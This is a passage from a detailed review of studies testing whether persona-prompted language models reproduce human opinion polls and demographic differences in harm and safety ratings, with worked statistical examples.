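Screening out bogus respondents did not always make the total more accurate. Before screening, the sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each, close to the actual result of 50% for Trump and 48% for Harris. After automated screening, Harris led by 6 points. The genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and most of the bogus ones claimed to have voted for Trump, the winner, so the two errors had cancelled out before screening. The errors of groups A and C cancel in a similar way in the invented example.

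Respondents who say "yes" to everything would do particular damage in a harm evaluation, because under the DICES rule one "yes" is enough to mark a conversation as unsafe. If a third of the genuine raters in a group find a reply unsafe, and 13% of the group's supposed members say "yes" regardless, the group's measured rate would be about 42%. The group would look unusually sensitive to harm, and the evaluator might fault a persona panel for failing to reproduce that sensitivity. Anyone who uses marketplace raters as the benchmark for a persona panel should screen them first, at least with trap questions. Screening won't catch everyone. Mercer classed about 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated, and counted only those in an easily spotted style.

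## Whether persona panels match real opinion surveys

Opinion polls are the fairest benchmark for a persona panel because their human data are far better than the data available for harm ratings. Pollsters have asked some questions for decades, often of samples large enough to give usable figures for subgroups, and they can regularly check their accuracy against election results. A persona panel that can't match a good poll is unlikely to match raters judging unfamiliar chatbot replies.

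In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys. They used the earth mover's distance to compare the models' answer probabilities with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. The models' answers were about as far from these groups' answers as Democrats' are from Republicans' on climate change. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

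A year later, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas copied from real ANES participants and asked how each persona felt about various social and political groups. The simulated averages were close to the human ones, but the relationships between people's traits and their answers were less accurate. Later tests with newer models have mostly found the same pattern.

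### Pew's test of digital twins

In *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*, Smith et al. (2026) at Pew Research Center asked whether AI could stand in for human survey-takers and concluded "not really". They tested digital twins, which are personas that each copy one real person. The twins estimated overall public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

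The team's chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* describes two further errors. The twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and they gave nearly unanimous answers to some questions that divided real people. The exaggeration could help explain why the twins represented both Republicans and Black adults poorly. These groups mostly vote for opposite parties, so a model that caricatured each would misrepresent both.

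Earlier in 2026, Pew Research Center described similar problems in other studies, including some of its own experiments. The AI estimates stereotyped groups, understated disagreement and represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Pew does not publish simulated opinion, and Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, promised that "real people, not machines" answer its surveys. Pew is therefore not a neutral judge of simulated opinion, but it is a non-profit and has less to gain from the result than a company that sells panels.

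### Accurate totals and inaccurate subgroups

The most detailed public figures come from Verasight, a US company that sells access to human panels and so benefits commercially when simulated respondents look bad. However, it published the prompts in its first two reports, so other researchers can repeat those tests.

In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) took a June 2025 poll of 1,500 US adults and wrote a persona for each respondent, giving their age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. He asked several OpenAI models how each persona would answer, and weighted the simulated and human answers the same way. On approval of Donald Trump, the average absolute error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, did best, and the newer o3 and GPT-5 did worse. The table shows some of GPT-4o-mini's results.

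| Group and answer | Real people | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All adults: approve of Trump | 42% | 39% |
| All adults: disapprove | 55% | 60% |
| All adults: don't know | 3% | 0% |
| Black adults: disapprove | 70% | 85% |
| Young adults: disapprove | 68% | 76% |
| Adults aged 30 to 44: approve | 37% | 47% |

The error of 4 points for the total falls between the 2.6 points that Mercer and Lau found for probability panels and the 5.8 points they found for opt-in samples. But this comparison makes the model look better than it should, because each persona stated the person's party and ideology, which had also made votes easy for GPT-3 to predict. Morris did not report how well a simple rule would have done, such as having every Republican approve and every Democrat disapprove, so we can't tell how much the language model contributed.

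The subgroup errors were larger. Morris gives an average of 8 points across the groups he examined. Two later Verasight reports put the error higher. *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* puts it at more than 10 points, and *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* adds that it could reach 30 points in the smallest groups. Some of this is chance error in the human poll. A sample of 1,500 would include roughly 180 Black adults, and their measured disapproval could easily be 6 or 7 points from the truth, but a 15-point gap is too big to dismiss as chance.

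The errors also differed in direction. The panel understated approval of Trump by 3 points among all adults but overstated it by 10 among people aged 30 to 44. GPT-4o-mini misclassified about a fifth of Trump's opponents as supporters and about a fifth of his supporters as opponents. Many of these mistakes cancelled out in the total, as the errors for groups A and C did in the invented example.

Evaluators would most like to use personas for groups that are hard to recruit. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) tested whether models might be most useful for these groups and found that accuracy fell substantially for less common ones, such as Black Republicans.

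### Newer models, more information and more personas

Verasight's second test addressed two possible objections to Morris's first test, which used a small model and a short persona. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) used GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and told it to reason through each trait step by step. They added official records of whether each person had voted in 2024. The fullest version also included each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs.

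They compared four set-ups on three questions, and a different set-up came first on each. For Trump approval, the original model with the original persona was the most accurate, and GPT-5 with all the extra information was the least. That same set-up was the best on voting intentions for the 2026 congressional elections, where it came within one point of the human poll. On whether the country should deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status, GPT-5 was off by 11.3 points even with all the extra information. (The second report identifies the best model from the first as GPT-4o, not GPT-4o-mini, and the company's reports don't resolve the difference.)

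The extra information made GPT-5 better at matching individuals without making the totals more accurate. The accuracy of a total depends on whether the individual errors cancel out, so correcting some mistakes about Trump's supporters but not the mistakes about his opponents can push the total further from the truth.

Examples of real answers did not help either. In his first test, Morris showed GPT-4o-mini 50 personas along with the real people's answers. The average error on Trump approval rose from 4 to 6 points, and the correlation between simulated and human subgroup results fell from 0.93 to 0.81.

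Verasight went on to test a wider range of questions. In December 2025, it invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, put them to 2,000 US adults, and had a model answer for the same people. The simulated answers failed to reproduce the human ones on political and non-political topics alike, according to Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*

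Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a later series of experiments with a digital-twin system called THESEUS. The average error was 6.8 points with 500 simulated people and 6.7 points with 5,000, as expected if the error comes mainly from bias, which a larger sample does not reduce. Newer models, combinations of several models and live news did not help, and some of them made the answers worse.

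Election results provide a benchmark that Verasight does not control. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated polls with same-day polling averages in 14 Senate races. It uses the root-mean-square error of the margin between the two main parties, which gives large misses extra weight. The error was 8.3 points for the simulated polls and 6.4 for the polling averages.

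That result is weaker evidence against simulation than the subgroup errors are. With 14 races, the whole difference could come from one race in which the simulation missed by 20 points and the polls were exactly right. An error in the margin is also about twice the error in each party's share, so 8.3 points on the margin corresponds to about 4 points on the share, similar to the best result for Trump approval. The simulated polls were not much worse than the real ones, on a question that people answer mostly according to party loyalty.

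### Whether the persona adds anything

Verasight compared simulated answers with human ones, but an evaluator also needs to know whether the persona improves the model's answers. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They took 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and built personas from real respondents, using up to eight traits: gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Two small models, Llama-2-13B (Meta, 2023) and Qwen3-4B (Alibaba, 2025), answered each question with and without the persona, across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

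The researchers counted how often the simulated answer was the same as the real person's. Random guessing would match 27.3% of the time.

| Respondents | Llama-2-13B, no persona | Llama-2-13B, persona | Qwen3-4B, no persona | Qwen3-4B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.0% | 36.6% | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Lower education (45 people) | 32.9% | 36.2% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| Unemployed (181) | 34.7% | 36.5% | 36.9% | 39.2% |
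| Black (206) | 33.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Aged 50 to 59 (about 340) | 37.4% | 36.0% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Buddhist (27) | 34.7% | 36.0% | 40.9% | 38.3% |

Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B both beat random guessing, but the personas had almost no overall effect. Accuracy fell slightly for Llama-2-13B and rose slightly for Qwen3-4B, and neither change was statistically significant. A second measure, which gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales, did not improve for either model. The persona made little difference on most questions, and the largest changes were limited to a few.

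Personas moved error from some groups to others. They made both models more accurate for unemployed people and less accurate for people in their fifties. The largest changes tended to occur in the smallest groups, where chance has the most influence. Both models had been particularly inaccurate for people with little education, and personas narrowed that gap. But none of the subgroup differences in the table was significant. The abstract's claim that personas significantly worsened performance in many cases is stronger than the paper's results support.

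This test measures how often personas match individuals, so it can give a higher score to a panel that represents the population less accurately. Suppose 60% of a group would answer "yes" to a question and 40% "no", and nothing in the personas indicates who would give which answer. A panel with the correct 60–40 split would match real individuals 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a panel in which everyone answers "yes" would match 60% of the time despite showing no disagreement. Low scores in the table therefore don't prove that the models got the distributions wrong, and a persona that improved the distribution might not raise the score.

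Prolific, another company that recruits human participants, compared distributions directly by surveying 996 people in the United States and trying to reproduce the results with increasingly detailed simulations. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that demographic personas tripled the error compared with asking the model to estimate the overall result. The personas' separate answers evidently did not reflect all the information in the model about how the public would divide.

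### Why some panels exaggerate group differences and others shrink them

These studies seem to err in opposite directions. Pew's digital twins exaggerated the differences between groups. GPT-4o-mini did the same for Black adults, whose disapproval of Trump was 15 points above the national figure in the human poll and 25 points above it in the simulation. But THESEUS's estimates for Democrats, Republicans and independents were all too close to an even split. Its errors were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 overall.

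Both errors can arise from how a method turns a model's uncertainty into answers. Suppose 70% of group X and 40% of group Y support a policy, and the model estimates both figures correctly. Morris asked the model for the response that was "most likely given the question and persona". A model that followed this instruction exactly would answer "support" for every persona in X and "oppose" for every persona in Y. Other traits in the personas would change some of these answers, but the method would still favour each group's typical view.

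Every group's answers instead move towards the middle when the model can't predict which side a persona would take, or when a method blends predictions that disagree. In the last row of this invented example, half the personas in each group answer as the real group does, and the other half choose either answer with equal probability.

| | Support in X | Support in Y | Gap between groups | Total support |
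|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 55% |
| Every persona gives its group's most likely answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
| Half the personas answer at random | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 52.5% |

Both panels come within 5 points of the correct total, but one more than triples the gap between the groups and the other halves it. This explanation is an inference from how the methods work. Running the same personas through both methods and comparing the gaps could test it.

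If it is right, no standard correction will fix a persona panel. An evaluator who assumed that personas always exaggerate the gap between groups would shrink it, making a panel like THESEUS even less accurate. Evaluators have to estimate the size and direction of the error from each group's human answers to similar questions.

### Familiar questions and new ones

Persona panels did best on the questions that American pollsters ask most often. When Verasight compared THESEUS with human polling, the gap was 2.1 points for Trump approval and 1.8 points for congressional voting intentions, but it reached 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. This is probably because the models' training data include years of published results for the familiar questions, often broken down by party, age and race. A model can reproduce these patterns without being able to predict what a particular kind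 of person would think about something new.

GPT-4o-mini can't have memorized the June 2025 result, since its training data ended before Trump's second term began. But opinion of Trump follows party lines so closely that old polls predict new ones well. To test the model without such polls to draw on, Morris asked about a proposal that had become prominent only after the training data ended. The proposal would limit cities' power to pass zoning rules that block dense housing.

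| Answer | Real people | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep the rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulation showed the less popular position as the majority view, and its average error was about 21 points, five times the error on Trump approval. It also missed all the undecided people, who made up more than a quarter of the human sample.

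The zoning proposal was only one question, and it differed from Trump approval in more than its novelty. It did not divide people neatly by party, so the most useful facts in the persona helped little, and many people had no opinion. Familiarity also isn't enough, since GPT-5 missed by 11.3 points on immigration, which pollsters ask about often. The training-data explanation fits the overall pattern, but researchers have not separated the effect of the model having seen a question before from the effect of the answers being easy to predict from someone's party.

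Safety evaluations are at a disadvantage on both counts. Their items are usually new pieces of text that nobody has polled about, such as the last reply in a conversation. The usual demographic traits also predict little about how a person rates harm, and none is as informative as party is for Trump approval. Raters also need to be able to say that they are unsure, and a model that never chooses that option will give a definite rating where a person would have expressed doubt. The 21-point error on zoning is therefore a more realistic guide to a new safety question than the 4-point error on Trump approval.

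Testing on old safety datasets can hide this problem. DICES has been public since 2023, so a newer model may have been trained on its conversations and ratings, and a good score could reflect memorization. An evaluator can avoid this by writing new items, collecting ratings from a small human panel, and keeping both private until the model has answered.

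## Whether simulated raters judge harm as real groups do

In the most detailed test of simulated raters so far, *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, persona prompts often made accuracy worse. When researchers told instruction-tuned models to rate offensive comments as a Black person would, the models' answers moved further from those of real Black raters than they had been with no persona at all. (A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is the same model after further training to follow instructions.)

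Other studies report better results, but most used easier tests. Some checked only whether a persona moved ratings in the right direction, and one had models predict a group's view instead of answering as its members.

### How the test worked

Occhipinti and colleagues used five-point ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were or how intimate tweets were. The raters had reported their gender, age, race and education. The data cover 7,210 texts and 971 raters. The paper gives a total of 43,402 judgments, although its counts for the three tasks add up to 47,740. The researchers had to leave out groups with too few raters, including Hispanic and non-binary people.

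The 23 models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters and came from five families: Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024), Gemma 3 (Google, 2025), Qwen 3 (Alibaba, 2025), and the more recent Ministral 3 (Mistral) and OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI). They included both the base and instruction-tuned versions of eleven models, and only the instruction-tuned version of a twelfth.

The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five options with the answers of one group of raters. Their similarity score turns the earth mover's distance (EMD) into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

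s = 1 − EMD / 4

The effect of a persona is the change in this score, with the same group's ratings as the benchmark both times:

Δs = s(with persona) − s(without persona)

The comment about laws on women's bodies, which four women rated, shows how the calculation works. The table gives the share of answers at or below each option.

| | A (not offensive) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four women | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
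| Llama 3.1 70B, no persona | 0% | 7% | 47% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, woman persona | 84% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Without a persona, the gaps between the model's rating and the women's are 0.50, 0.43, 0.28 and 0.24. They add up to 1.45, so s is 1 − 1.45/4, or 0.638. With the persona, the gaps add up to 1.30 and s is 0.675. The persona therefore counts as an improvement of about 0.04, even though the model went from exaggerating the offence to almost missing it. One comment with four raters is weak evidence, but each model's results average about 268,000 such comparisons.

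### Whose judgments models match without a persona

Across the three tasks combined, unconditioned models' ratings were most similar to those of White raters and raters with a college degree. On average, similarity to White raters exceeded similarity to Black raters by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Closing those gaps would require moving 36% and 19% of the answers, respectively, by one step on the scale. Models matched men and women equally well.

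The pattern was weaker for offensiveness, the task most like a safety evaluation. Nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models matched White raters better than they matched Black raters, with an average gap of only 0.023. Nine of the 12 also came closest to raters with a high school education or less, rather than to college graduates.

Part of the racial gap arises because some groups gave few ratings. Only one Black or Asian rater had rated many of the texts, and a single rating has no spread for a model's probabilities to match. To test this explanation, the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text and repeated the comparison. Most of the gap disappeared for base models. It shrank for instruction-tuned models, but every model still matched White raters best. The order of the groups is therefore better established than the size of the gaps.

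Sun, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, found the same racial order with a simpler measure, the distance between a model's single rating and a group's average. All nine models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave ratings closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Both studies took their offensiveness and politeness ratings from the same dataset, POPQUORN, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Still, both give evaluators reason not to treat a model prompted without a persona as a neutral rater.

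### An average near zero hid opposite effects

Persona prompts improved 10 of the 11 base models, by an average of 0.014. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect on these 12 was close to zero, so an evaluator who looked only at the average could miss the five models that got worse.

Gains for some groups offset losses for others in the average. Personas brought instruction-tuned models closer to White raters, men, and people with a high school or college education, but moved them away from Black raters, Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The average also gave equal weight to eight age bands, for which personas had no clear effect, and this diluted the losses further.

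The losses were largest for offensiveness. The table shows how the similarity score of instruction-tuned models changed on that task.

| Persona | Change in similarity to the real group |
|---|---|
| Asian | −0.035 |
| Woman | −0.035 |
| Black | −0.074 |
| Black woman | −0.087 |

A change of −0.074 is equivalent to moving 30% of the answers one step in the wrong direction. The average change for all groups on this task was only −0.011. Naming two traits did not solve the problem either, as the result for Black women was the worst in the study. Its 95% interval runs from −0.132 to −0.051, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

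Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones rated the texts more like humans did, with a correlation of 0.85 between size and similarity to human ratings. But across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation (0.016) with how much a persona helped. A model can learn what people in general find offensive without learning how one group differs from the rest. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether this holds for today's much larger commercial models.

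### Why the Black persona reduced accuracy

The researchers also compared the shift each persona produced with the real difference between the group it represents and the average rater. They scored the five options from 0 (not offensive at all) to 1 (very offensive), in steps of 0.25.

| Group | Real difference from the average rater | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
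| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than the average rater did, but the Black persona raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models by about 50% more than the real difference. The woman persona also raised ratings, although women's ratings were almost identical to the average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a persona activates a stereotype about who takes offence. The result for women is their best evidence, since there was almost no real difference to exaggerate.

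The shift reduced accuracy because instruction-tuned models already rated the comments as more offensive than people did, so raising the ratings further moved them in the wrong direction. The loss in similarity for Black raters (0.074) is almost as large as the shift (0.080), which suggests that nearly all of the movement was away from the human answers. Overshoot alone doesn't explain the loss. If a model's unconditioned ratings had matched the average rater's, they would have been 0.052 too low for Black raters, and a shift of 0.080 would have brought them closer, to 0.028 too high.

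The White persona probably helped for the same reason. It lowered the ratings, and they had been too high.

Politeness ratings show the reverse pattern. Without personas, models gave the emails an average politeness of 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people, so personas that raised the ratings improved the score. Yet only 5 of the 11 personas shifted ratings in the same direction as the real group's difference from the average. For example, Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but the Asian persona made both base and instruction-tuned models rate them as more polite. Most of the improvement came from raising ratings that were too low overall, rather than from reproducing differences between groups.

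Subtracting one group's shift from another's removes some of this general error. The real gap between Black and White raters on offensiveness was 0.070. Personas produced a gap of 0.106 in instruction-tuned models and a nearly correct 0.075 in base models. The real gap between women and men was close to zero, but personas produced one of 0.043 in instruction-tuned models and 0.018 in base models. So the personas carried some information about race. But these are averages over 1,500 comments, and a model could get the average gap right without identifying the comments that divide the groups.

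### Base models compared with instruction-tuned models

The matched pairs suggest that instruction tuning causes the uneven effects. The base models moved closer to every group when given its persona, while their instruction-tuned versions moved closer to some groups and away from others. Prompt format is a possible confound, since the instruction-tuned models received the prompt in a chat format and the base models received it as plain text.

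Base models could also have gained by luck. They spread their probability almost evenly over the five options, and reshaping a nearly flat distribution can raise its score even if the new shape doesn't reflect the group's views. The researchers therefore checked how often a model's most likely answer was also the group's most common one. On this measure, the average benefit of a persona for base models rose from 0.014 to 0.032, so the benefit appears to be real.

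Without personas, instruction-tuned models were already 0.077 closer to the human ratings than base models, more than five times the average improvement that personas brought to base models. An evaluator choosing among these set-ups would usually do best with an instruction-tuned model and no persona, though it matches some groups better than others.

Instruction tuning also helps less on questions that divide people. *SimBench* compared 13 pairs of models on a score where 100 is a perfect match with people's answers and 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions that most people answered alike. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions instruction tuning lowered the score.

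This is probably because a base model learns to give some probability to every answer that people commonly write, while later training rewards it for producing one preferred answer. Rewarding one answer works well when people agree, but evaluators recruit varied panels mainly for items on which people disagree.

### Smaller tests with mixed or better results

Sun and colleagues named the group in the question, asking, for example, how offensive a White person would find a text. Naming the race helped GPT-3.5 predict Black raters' views of offensiveness but made no difference to GPT-4. It increased both models' errors in predicting Black raters' views of politeness. No group or model family benefited consistently.

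The most favourable evidence for personas comes from *Personas with Attitudes* by Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2025). They inserted the word "black" or "conservative" into short persona descriptions that mentioned neither race nor politics, such as one of a hotel receptionist who hates fake news. Two small models then rated the toxicity of anti-Black posts and posts in African American English from 1 to 5.

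In an earlier study of human raters, Sap and colleagues (2022) found that conservatives were less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Black raters found anti-Black posts more toxic than White raters did.

| Posts | Model | Black personas | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | Qwen2-7B (Alibaba, 2024) | 3.39 | 3.43 |
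| African American English | Mistral-7B (Mistral, 2023) | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Anti-Black | Qwen2-7B | 4.69 | 4.61 |
| Anti-Black | Mistral-7B | 4.51 | 4.58 |

Three of the four comparisons go in the expected direction, but all four differences are smaller than 0.1 points. Only the effects for Qwen2-7B on anti-Black posts were statistically significant, and Mistral-7B's difference on those posts went in the opposite direction. Fröhling and colleagues also count as a success that Black personas gave lower ratings to posts in African American English. Sap and colleagues had predicted this difference from theory but found no conclusive evidence of it in people's ratings, so the models may have reproduced an expectation about Black raters rather than how they actually rate.

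The averages hide some larger and more convincing effects. One post used a racial slur in the friendly way that some Black speakers do. Qwen2-7B's Black personas rated it 2.31 points less toxic than its conservative personas did. Sap and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement among people, with conservative raters judging posts containing the word as more racist. At least on posts like this, the model seems to predict which people would object and why.

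Fröhling and colleagues tested only the direction of the differences. The instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues studied would also pass that test for race, because their Black personas rated comments as more offensive than their White personas did, as real raters do. But the models failed a stricter test that compared the full distribution of answers with the real group's. Getting the direction right could be enough for choosing which items to send to a human panel, but an evaluator who wants to report what share of Black users would object needs the answers themselves to be accurate.

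Refusals can also distort these tests, because if a model refuses to rate the worst items, its remaining answers no longer represent the whole set. GPT-3.5 often declined to rate offensiveness when Sun and colleagues' prompts mentioned Black people. Fröhling and colleagues excluded several Llama models because safety training kept the models from rating toxic posts consistently. Occhipinti and colleagues avoided the problem by reading the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. For offensiveness, adding a persona barely changed the total probability of those letters.

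### Asking a model to forecast a group's view

A model can also estimate a group's opinion without role-playing its members. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic. They checked the estimates against ratings from at least 50 members of the group in question.

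A single estimate from any of three OpenAI models was more accurate than one person's estimate for every gender group. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would object, and women were particularly inaccurate about men. A single model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

Amin and colleagues explain the result by splitting the average squared error of k combined estimates into three parts:

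average squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here V is the variance of a single estimate, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimators. Only the last part shrinks as k grows. The middle part remains because people with similar backgrounds make similar mistakes. People's estimates vary a lot, so V is large and the average of a few estimates is unreliable. A model gives nearly the same estimate each time, so its V is small, and it is more accurate than one person or a few. Asking the model again helps little because most of its error is bias.

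Three to five raters are a weak standard of comparison because their average is imprecise. If a group is evenly split over a comment, the average of three raters has a standard error of 29 percentage points and the average of five has one of 22, compared with 10 for a panel of 25. The result supports using a model in place of a tiny panel or a colleague's guess, but not in place of a panel that has 25 people in each group.

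The models did worse at predicting differences between groups. In a test by Amin and colleagues, people significantly outperformed most of the models at identifying how men and non-binary people would differ on each comment.

Letting models reason at length before answering did not reliably help. In four pairs of models, with and without a reasoning mode, reasoning made the estimates for non-binary people more biased. In their written reasoning, the models tended to drift from estimating what people would say to applying rules about what counts as toxic, which may explain the added bias. *SimBench* likewise found no meaningful benefit from extra reasoning.

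Despite these limits, forecasting looks more promising than role-play. Amin and colleagues cite work by Meister and colleagues (2025) in which models described the distribution of opinions more accurately than they reproduced it through role-play. Prolific's experiment with demographic personas supported the same conclusion. An evaluator who wants only a group's overall view should try asking a model directly for the percentage before building a persona panel.

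### Errors that depend on whom the content targets

A model's accuracy can depend on which group the content is about, as well as on which group of raters it is compared with. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages and found 1,580 pairs of traits that the models combined unusually often, such as being Jewish and working in finance. A panel of 247 people in the UK then rated how far each pairing reinforced a harmful stereotype, as did the same 23 models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models rated the pairings without personas.

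The average model rating and the average human rating had a correlation of 0.64, so the models' ratings account for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in the human ratings. Some of the rest of that variation must be chance error, since only about eight people judged each pairing.

Overall, the models rated the pairings only 0.11 points lower than people did on the five-point scale. But they underestimated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, income, education and immigration status by 0.13 to 0.31 points, and overestimated the harm of gender stereotypes by 0.12 points. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of work on fairness and safety training, which may have made models overcautious about it.

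About 90% of the human panel was White, so the benchmark mostly reflects how White people in the UK judge stereotypes about other groups. It can't measure how far the models' judgments are from those of the people the stereotypes describe.

These errors matter for persona panels because the effect of a persona on accuracy depends on how the model rates harm without it. If a model already rates a gender stereotype as too harmful, a persona that raises its ratings will make the error worse. The same persona could improve the model's rating of a stereotype about immigrants, which was too low. No one has directly tested how personas combine with these errors, but the errors suggest that evaluators shouldn't apply one correction to every kind of content.

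### Direct evidence on chatbot safety is thin

Safety evaluators ask about more than offensiveness. The DICES questions also cover misinformation, political content and brand promotion, and a model may have no stereotype about which groups object to those. Occhipinti and colleagues left DICES out because its three answer options don't form a five-point scale and because it groups raters by generation rather than age band. Their results may therefore not carry over to chatbot replies like those in DICES.

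*SimBench* includes DICES-990 but combines all the raters' answers, so a model could do well on that test and still misjudge every group. To test predictions for particular groups, *SimBench* instead used five large opinion surveys and chose questions on which groups differed strongly. Five of the best models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower when predicting a specific group's answers than when predicting the general population's. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, compared with 1.2 points for gender. These results show that specific groups are harder to predict, but not that naming the group made the models worse, because the benchmark changed along with the prompt.

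Even for whole populations, the models were far from reliable. The best of the 45, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), averaged 40.8 out of 100 across the two kinds of test, and ten did worse than giving every option the same probability.

Amin and colleagues ran the most direct test of group differences. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B (2025) to predict how groups in DICES-350 had judged chatbot replies. Its errors were generally larger for less common racial groups, and larger for Black raters than for White raters. DICES-350 has about as many Black raters as White ones, so chance error in the benchmark should affect both groups about equally. The difference in error between these two groups therefore probably comes from the model.

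The errors also rose as the groups became narrower, such as when the researchers combined race with gender and education. This finding is harder to interpret because each added trait leaves fewer raters in the group, which makes the benchmark noisier. The measured error would therefore rise even if the model predicted every group equally well. Amin and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Movva, Koh and Pierson, which found that models could approximate average safety ratings but struggled with differences between groups. Saakyan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about raters from different cultures.

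In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) built a set of 43,050 prompts from DICES and asked three models to rate their safety, given a demographic description. GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) gave prompts an average risk of 0.36 when the description was of someone aged 18 to 25, and 0.46 when it was of someone over 40. The researchers did not compare these ratings with those of real people, so the study does not show whether real age groups differ this much, or at all.

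The main measures Naseem and colleagues use also can't show whether simulated raters judge harm as real groups do. One measures how much a model's ratings vary between demographic groups and treats less variation as better, so a model that ignored the demographic description would get a perfect score. Another, which they call reliability, measures how consistent the ratings are within each type of harm. They conclude that this kind of evaluation can be "scalable and demographically robust", but a persona panel that ignores real disagreement would look robust on these measures too.

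Researchers could run a better test with existing data by giving a model the DICES-350 conversations with and without each persona, then comparing both sets of answers with the real group's. Aroyo and colleagues provide separate verdicts on harmful content, unfair bias and policy violations, as well as an overall verdict. If personas reduced accuracy on unfair bias but not on policy violations, that would support the idea that they make the model rely on stereotypes about who takes offence. A drop in accuracy on every category would mean the problem is more general. Newer models would also need testing on unpublished conversations, in case they have memorised DICES.

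## Whether a persona panel keeps disagreement within a group

Persona panels usually show much less disagreement within a group than real people do. This can happen even when a panel matches every group's average. It matters because members of the same group disagree about harm far more than the groups' averages differ.

### Most disagreement is within groups

The law of total variance splits the variation in people's answers into two parts:

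total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

Both parts weight each group by its share of the population. For a yes-or-no question, the variance within a group is p(1 − p), where p is the share who answer "yes". In the invented example, 30% of group A, 35% of group B and 60% of group C call a reply unsafe, which gives:

- **Within groups:** 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.218
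- **Between groups:** 0.6 × (0.300 − 0.345)² + 0.3 × (0.350 − 0.345)² + 0.1 × (0.600 − 0.345)² = 0.008
- **Total:** 0.345 × 0.655 = 0.226

Group C objects twice as often as group A, but differences between the groups account for only about 3% of the total variance. If every persona gave its group's average answer, the panel would keep only that 3%. The proportion is realistic, since demographic traits explained a similarly small share of the variance in the safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined.

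### How a panel can miss a third of the population

Suppose each persona must choose between "safe" and "unsafe", which rules out an average answer, and gives its group's most common answer. Every persona in groups A and B then says "safe" and every persona in group C says "unsafe", so 10% of the panel objects, compared with 34.5% of the population. A company that reviews replies only when at least 20% of the panel objects would not review this one. If 45% of group C objected instead of 60%, no persona on the panel would object, although 33% of the population still would.

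Real ratings of the "lynching tree" reply in DICES show the same effect. About 39% of a panel that was 90% White and 10% Black would object to the reply, but only 10% of a persona panel with the same mix would object if each persona gave its group's most common answer.

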